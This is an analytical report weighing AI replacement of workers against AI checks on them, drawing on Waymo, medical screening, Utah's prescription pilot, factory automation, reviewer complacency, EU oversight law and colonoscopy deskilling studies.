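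The cars differ too, and many human drivers have old ones without automatic braking. *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest generation human driven vehicles*, an analysis of insurance claims, partly corrects for this. Over 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo's taxis had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with people driving cars from 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%, according to Waymo (2024), which worked on the analysis with the insurer Swiss Re.

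These percentages imply that people in the newer cars had roughly 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Better safety features, and whatever else distinguishes people who drive newer cars, closed only a small part of the gap between human drivers and the taxis. This is the nearest available comparison between replacing drivers and checking them, and it strongly favours replacement. Not all of the newer cars had automatic braking, but even a check that halved their remaining claims would leave people with a much higher claim rate than the taxis.

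Waymo's taxis haven't driven far enough to show whether they prevent deaths. At the American average of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, ordinary traffic would produce three or four deaths over the 271 million miles Waymo has driven, too few for a useful comparison. Emanuel and Baker-Butler must therefore be extrapolating when they claim that cars with automatic safety features kill 70% more people than Waymo's would.

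The results also apply only to Waymo. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because they don't publish how many miles their vehicles drive.

### When every car makes the same mistake

California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November 2026, calling the taxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of the taxis had driven into a closed construction zone on Highway 101. On another freeway, one tried to pass police officers who were deliberately slowing the traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and the cars hit nothing.

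Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city that had them. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the company's second halt on California freeways in 2026. Waymo also recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they had entered closed lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

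These failures barely affect the crash statistics, and Waymo's comparison with human drivers doesn't cover freeways. Averages can therefore hide the risk that a fault in shared software could send every car that meets a road closure into it, whereas a person who misreads the closure endangers one car.

Shared software also lets one update fix a problem across the whole fleet, if the update works. In 2025 Waymo updated its taxis to stop them driving past school buses that were letting children on or off. Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that the regulator is now investigating whether the update worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo installed it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix*.

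### Breast screening with fewer readings

In Sweden's MASAI trial, AI replaced part of radiologists' work. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, an AI scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, and a second radiologist read only the scans with the highest scores.

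Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the standard group. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, also count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. The radiologists had missed some of these at screening. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. The difference could be due to chance, but the plausible range, from 35% fewer to 18% more in the AI group, makes a large increase in missed cancers unlikely.

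Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would probably have gone unnoticed until at least the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, though some might never have become dangerous.

MASAI tested the reduced reading and the AI's marks together. Dropping the second reader saved time but can hardly have helped find more cancers, so the additional cancers were probably found because of the AI's scores and marks.

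The German PRAIM study by Eisemann and colleagues allows a rougher but more detailed separation. The AI's alerts about suspicious scans that a radiologist had judged normal led to 0.8 cancer diagnoses per 1,000 women, so they could account for most of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 that screening with the AI found.

The AI's "normal" label added nothing to that gain, but it could be used to decide which scans radiologists read. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the scans with this label, about 1% of all the cancers they found. If nobody had read those scans, the programme would have missed those 20 cancers but cut its reading by more than half. The alert would still have worked on the other scans. PRAIM didn't test this, because two radiologists read every scan. The estimate therefore assumes that they would have read the remaining scans just as well.

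### Eye screening without a specialist

Diabetic eye disease is one of the few areas where a machine already makes a diagnosis by itself. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which its maker now sells as LumineticsCore. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software checks for retinopathy that is more than mild. If it finds any, it recommends seeing a specialist. Otherwise, it recommends another test in a year. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

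Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company that developed the software, and his colleagues tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. It detected 87% of the cases that an expert reading centre identified and correctly cleared about 90% of the other patients. It gave a result for 96% of the patients whose eyes the experts could assess.

Many people with diabetes never get the examination, which makes missing 13% of cases less serious than it may seem. A 2024 trial by Risa Wolf and colleagues offered the examination to 164 patients aged 8 to 21. Everyone offered the AI test at their diabetes clinic had it within six months, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist went.

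Wider coverage can outweigh lower accuracy, as in the example of eye screening in India. But patients also need follow-up care, and only 64% of the young people with an abnormal AI result went on to see a specialist. If the software also detected 87% of cases among the young people screened, about 56% of those with the disease would reach a specialist, still far more than 22%.

One product's results don't carry over to others. In 2021 Aaron Lee and colleagues tested seven retinopathy programs on images from almost 24,000 American veterans, and the share of cases they detected ranged from 51% to 86%. Conditions in clinics can also make a good program less useful. When Google tried its system in Thailand, the software rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images, often because nurses had taken them in poor light. Rejecting unclear images was the safe choice, but it could mean that a patient had to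 travel to a specialist unnecessarily.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah lets Doctronic, an AI service, renew prescriptions, a task that the law normally reserves for licensed professionals. The service has been available to residents since January 2026, under a scheme that lets the state waive laws for companies testing new technology. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) explains that the patient chooses a drug from a list of about 190, answers a few questions and pays $4. The AI can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

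The results published so far are for an AI whose work doctors review. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Doctronic's own doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time.

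The 97% figure is generous because only the renewals that the first doctor hadn't approved went to a second, so the second opinion could raise the approval rate but never lower it. Of every 10,000 requests, the AI would recommend renewing 7,200. The first doctor would hold back about 650 of those, and both doctors would hold back about 220. Some of this is ordinary disagreement between doctors. To find out how much, the company would need to have doctors review other doctors' renewals in the same way.

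The AI sent the other 28% of cases to a doctor, and the doctors thought it was too cautious in 31% of them. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could adjust the system to approve more. That might help patients, but the looser version would need its own test before doctors stopped reviewing its decisions.

Nonalgorithmic relays a later report by the broadcaster KUER that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September, or about a quarter. That is well below the earlier 72%, but the two figures may count different things, for example if many patients gave up before the AI made a recommendation.

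The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, but also no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found weaknesses, although the office thought ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed. These findings don't show whether patients end up healthier. A patient who renews a blood pressure drug online may skip the appointment where a doctor would have noticed that it wasn't working, and that harm could take years to appear.

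Doctors have also objected to how the state oversees the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the state signed it, and asked for the pilot to stop. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the pilot's five overseers were AI specialists, none of them doctors. They would need medical knowledge to recognise a dangerous renewal.

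### Factories with few workers

Tesla struggled when it tried to automate much of the assembly of its Model 3, even though a factory's owner controls the surroundings, which should make it easier to replace people there than on a road. It had aimed to make 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017, but made only about 2,400 in the entire last quarter. In April 2018 its chief executive, Elon Musk, called the excessive automation his mistake and wrote that "humans are underrated". Tesla removed a complicated network of conveyors. It reached 5,000 cars a week at the end of June, partly by adding an assembly line, housed in a tent, that relied more on people.

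One of the robots was supposed to lay glass-fibre mats on the battery packs, but it had trouble picking up the soft material. Musk told investors that when Tesla finally asked what the mats were for, it found the cars were no louder without them, and stopped using them. Tesla changed many other things that spring, so its recovery doesn't show how much of its trouble the automation itself had caused.

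Some factories run with almost nobody on the floor. FANUC, a Japanese company, has used robots to build other robots since 2001 and says they can work unattended for up to 30 days. Xiaomi opened a highly automated phone factory in Beijing in 2024. Both companies make standardised products from rigid parts, and both can scrap a faulty product before it reaches a customer. These descriptions come from the companies, which have not published the defect rates needed to compare these plants with a staffed line that uses mistake-proofing.

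Factories where machines have fully taken over the work are unusual. The International Federation of Robotics counted 162 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers worldwide in 2023. South Korea had the highest ratio, at 1,012 per 10,000, but still had about ten workers for each robot.

### Conditions that favour replacement

Replacement has worked best where the task has firm limits. The eye software is used to answer one question about one kind of photograph. Waymo's taxis drive only in areas the company has prepared for. Their recent failures involved construction crews, police officers and school buses, which temporarily change the usual rules of the road. Much skilled work involves exceptions like these, so a machine's record on the routine part of a job is a poor predictor of how well it would do the whole job.

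Outsiders also have to be able to count the outcome. Crashes and missed cases of retinopathy meet this requirement fairly well. Agreement between Doctronic and its own doctors doesn't, because a doctor who reads the same answers as the AI can make the same mistake.

A machine that works alone needs a safe way to stop when it can't handle a situation. The insulin pump in the Cambridge and Bern trial went back to a preset rate, and the eye software gives no result. Stopping safely is harder for a car. In San Francisco in October 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over as a safety measure while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet and making her injuries worse. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later gave up on driverless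 taxis.

Gradual release limits the damage from faults like this. Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. California could later close the freeways to it without closing the city streets. But each stage has to be large enough to reveal the harm that matters. In the Utah pilot's second phase, doctors are due to check 10% of cases. If the AI handled 2,300 renewals and one in 1,000 were dangerous, doctors who checked 10% would have about a four in five chance of seeing no dangerous renewals.

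## Who can oversee what: people as reviewers, and the loss of skill

In the second phase of Utah's pilot, doctors are due to check one in ten of the AI's prescription renewals. Organisations that hand a job to a machine usually keep a person to check its work. That person has to find rare mistakes, often while doing something else, and people do this badly.

### Why reviewers stop looking

In research on automation, complacency means watching a machine too little to notice when it fails. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, attributes both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention.

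People become complacent about an automated task when they also have manual tasks competing for their attention. For example, a nurse might have six patients, one of whom is on an automatic insulin pump. Attending to the other five gets something done, while checking the pump nearly always confirms that it is working. The nurse therefore has good reason to check the pump less often, and doing so usually causes no harm. Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither expertise nor simple practice prevents this complacency.

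Reliable machines make the problem worse. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, list the machine's reliability and consistency, along with workload, among the factors that affect how well people monitor it. If a reviewer needs five minutes to check an answer properly and the machine errs once in 20 answers, the reviewer will see an error about every 100 minutes. If it errs once in 1,000, the reviewer will see one about every 83 hours, or two working weeks. Someone who clicks "approve" after ten seconds will look just as good for most of that time and will finish far more cases.

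If competing tasks are the cause, people should review better when review is their only task. The radiologist who spent five hours sorting disagreements between X-ray reports and software had that advantage. An employer could also plant known errors among the machine's answers, to give reviewers something to find and to measure how many errors they miss.

### When a machine writes faster than people can read

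Even an attentive reviewer needs time, and software companies now have much more code to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The researchers counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reads before the company adopts them.

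By April 2026 the number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold. AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from 39% to 21%.

| What people did with each change | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and commented | 39 | About 65 |
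| Approved it without comment | 50 | About 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | About 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, but about nine times as many changes went through without any human review. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

Some of this was company policy. AI reviewers covered 84% of changes by the end, up from 19%, and the company had begun to approve some changes automatically. An approval without a comment also doesn't prove that nobody read the code, because a small, correct change may not need one.

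He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and bug fixes did not become more common after AI-written changes. But these measures only capture faults that somebody notices, and that may take longer when fewer people read the code. The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending, so other companies may see a smaller shift.

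Public code shows a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for changes that did was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors appropriately, so a few very active people may account for it. Among the contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so AI can't explain all of the difference.

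### Responsibility without the means to use it

American, European and World Health Organization guidance all recommends that clinicians review and approve what AI produces. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinician in the loop*, published in the medical journal BMJ, that this moves responsibility for AI's safety from developers to doctors. The guidance also assumes that clinicians who are already short of time can look after patients and catch the errors of systems whose workings they cannot see.

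In their example, an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool then flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the warning, the patient may have a needless biopsy, but the doctor takes on little extra work or risk. If the doctor rejects it, the doctor has to document the reasons, reassure the patient, and risk liability for a late cancer diagnosis if the AI was right.

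This example is closer to an automated check than to replacement, because the endocrinologist does the examination and the software checks the result. The argument therefore counts against checks too, but less strongly, because the endocrinologist has seen the patient and formed a view before the warning appears. Someone who approves a machine's finished report may have done neither, yet can face the same liability.

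Legal scholar Nicholson Price reaches a similar conclusion in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), writing that the idea that physicians bear final responsibility "poorly reflects the reality of modern medical technology". Medical Protection (2025), an organisation that defends clinicians against legal claims, published an article warning that treating human review as the ultimate safeguard overestimates how reliable people are. The organisation's members would benefit if courts agreed, but the evidence on complacency supports the warning.

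Moving all the responsibility to developers would also be a mistake. A developer can make errors rarer and easier to spot, but the hospital decides how many cases each doctor reviews in an hour. *Who's really in the loop?*, an article in The Lancet, criticizes current rules for making individuals responsible while hiding the institution's part.

A commentary described in Duke Health's *Comment* argues that overseers need knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a way to intervene. These conditions are also a reasonable test of whether it is fair to blame a reviewer. A doctor with 20 seconds per case lacks the time, so whoever set that pace should bear most of the blame for a missed error.

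### What the law asks of an overseer

Laws often require human oversight without evidence that people can provide it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed about 40 policies and found that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the policies can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable, because officials can point to the person supervising it. He would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its plan for oversight works, and submit both to public review.

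Green's evidence concerns government decisions, such as who receives a benefit, where the correct answer is often disputed. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. This time pressure is also familiar in hospitals.

Under the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*), a company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that people can understand, monitor and override it. They must also be able to interrupt it so that it halts "in a safe state". This last condition matters because stopping can itself cause harm, as when a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

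Article 14 also says that overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness is a weak remedy if the cause is too many competing tasks. *Automation bias in the AI Act* similarly criticizes the Act for concentrating on the companies that supply AI and doing too little about the design and working conditions that cause the bias. Article 14 does provide for measures that the employer carries out, but it sets no minimum time per case or maximum caseload.

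None of these requirements is in force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July.

| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The same regulation narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude AI intended only for aspects of quality control that don't concern safety. A camera used to check phone cases for scratches would therefore not count, while one used to check for a missing brake part probably would.

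### Whether people lose the skill

An overseer who takes over from a machine also has to be able to do the job. The best-known evidence that AI can weaken this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The software marked possible growths on the screen while the doctor worked. Because of a separate trial, it was on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years' experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

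Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The Hospitalist reports that the rate fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts.

The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and the patients differed. Those in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found that the rate fell. But the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, so a change in who was referred could have contributed. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that seasonal differences are possible.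 The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per patient as before, so they may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

The doctors seem more likely to have looked less carefully than to have lost a skill built up over decades, since only three months had passed and they still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI. Rogelberg (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected over-reliance.

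Later studies did not find the same fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often doctors found a growth at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
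|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither group's performance changed significantly from beginning to end, but the trial was too small to rule out a real change. For the experienced doctors, the plausible range includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

Both studies could also be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any carelessness may wear off once people know the software is gone. The Norwegian trial also excluded growths smaller than 5 mm, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed.

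A Japanese study is closer to the Polish design. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at a hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms. Adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline over three years. But the study covered only one hospital, and three years' extra experience could have hidden a loss of skill. Together, the studies make temporary over-reliance plausible but give little evidence of lasting harm to skill.

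If the Polish result is right, it also means that trials can overstate the benefit of AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If using AI had already lowered the same doctors' unaided rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a gain of 8.1 points would bring them to 30.5%, only about 2 points above their rate before they used AI. A trial that compares the same doctors on days with and without AI would not measure the earlier decline.

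The Polish doctors still did the whole procedure themselves, so the result counts against checks as well as replacement. Replacement is the greater risk to skill, though, because it can remove practice altogether. Bainbridge's warning about operators who take over only in emergencies applies to a doctor who has not done a colonoscopy for years, and even more to one who never learned how.

Some checks may instead build skill. In Nairobi, clinicians who could see AI Consult's alerts set off fewer red ones as the weeks passed. They may have learned from the alerts, or they may only have learned to write notes that didn't trigger them. AI Consult gives a reason for each alert, whereas a box around a growth shows the doctor where to look but not how to find the next one. To test whether its clinicians had learned, Penda could hide the alerts for a random sample of visits and have someone observe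 the care.

### Four arrangements compared

The arrangements for giving insulin and other drugs differ in how much control they leave to people. The table describes each one as its designers intended it to work.

| | Machine checks a person | Person reviews a machine | Machine and people divide the cases | Machine works alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see an error first? | The worker or the check | The reviewer | People on their own cases, auditors on the machine's | Alarms, auditors or the person harmed |
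| Who can stop the work? | The worker | The reviewer | People on their own cases, a manager on the machine's | An operator, or the machine itself |
| Who can do the job if the machine fails? | The same worker | The reviewer, if still in practice | The people on the other cases, if there are enough | Trained staff, if any remain |
| Who answers for harm? | Mainly the worker | Usually the reviewer | Depends on who had the case and who assigned it | The company or hospital that runs it |
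| What record remains? | The person's decision, the alert and the response | The machine's answer and an approval | Separate records for each group of cases | The machine's logs |

An automated check does best on most of these questions because the worker is already involved when something goes wrong, though a hard stop takes away some of the worker's control.

Having a person review a machine looks nearly as good in the table, but it depends most on the reviewer paying attention and produces the least informative records. An approval without comment shows who was responsible, but not whether they read anything. An automated check that runs after a person has decided records both judgements, so a hospital can investigate disagreements to estimate how often the person and the machine are each wrong. A hospital that uses reviewers could get similar information by having them judge a random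 sample of cases before they see the machine's answer.

Dividing cases between a machine and people can leave a hospital short of staff when the machine fails. Suppose the machine handles 600 of every 1,000 cases and the hospital employs enough people for the other 400. During a failure, those people have two and a half times their usual work, including routine cases they may not have seen for months. The hospital can pay for spare staff, accept delays, or keep a second machine that is unlikely to fail at the same time.

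A machine that works alone leaves people the least direct control, but it can make responsibility clearer. When a driverless taxi hits someone, there is no driver to take the blame for the company's software. The taxi's logs may also be a better record of the seconds before a crash than a driver's account. The logs help only if investigators can get them and the company cannot decide by itself what they mean.

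### A check also watches the worker

A barcode system has to record what a nurse does in order to catch mistakes. Managers can use those records to find scanners that need repair, or to rank and discipline nurses. Penda used its records to coach clinicians on red alerts. But workers who fear punishment have reason to hide problems, for example by scanning a copied wristband or rewriting a note until the alert goes away.

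Alert counts are also a poor measure of how careful someone is. Suppose two nurses each give 2,000 doses, and a check flags 90% of errors and 5% of correct doses. If one nurse makes 20 errors and the other makes 40, the first will get about 117 alerts and the second about 134. The second nurse makes twice as many errors but gets only about 15% more alerts, because most alerts are for correct doses.

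| | Errors | Real alerts | False alerts | Total alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First nurse | 20 | 18 | 99 | 117 |
| Second nurse | 40 | 36 | 98 | 134 |

The second nurse makes twice as many errors but sets off only 15% more alerts. A nurse with sicker patients and more complicated drugs could easily set off more alerts than either while making fewer errors. To compare nurses fairly, a manager would need someone to examine the alerts and account for differences between their patients.

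Records can also make workers look guilty in hindsight. If a patient has a bad reaction, a lawyer can find the alert the doctor dismissed, but may not mention the hundreds of false alerts the doctor was right to dismiss. Doctors who know this may follow warnings they believe are wrong, as in the thyroid example. The records can protect workers too, by showing that a nurse tried to scan a broken label or that the software approved a dose it should have stopped.

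European law will regulate some of these uses. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that Annex III covers AI used in employment, including systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers. A hospital that buys an AI check for patient safety and then uses its records to appraise nurses could therefore face further legal duties from December 2027. It could avoid much of the problem by giving managers figures for whole wards and showing names only to a safety team.
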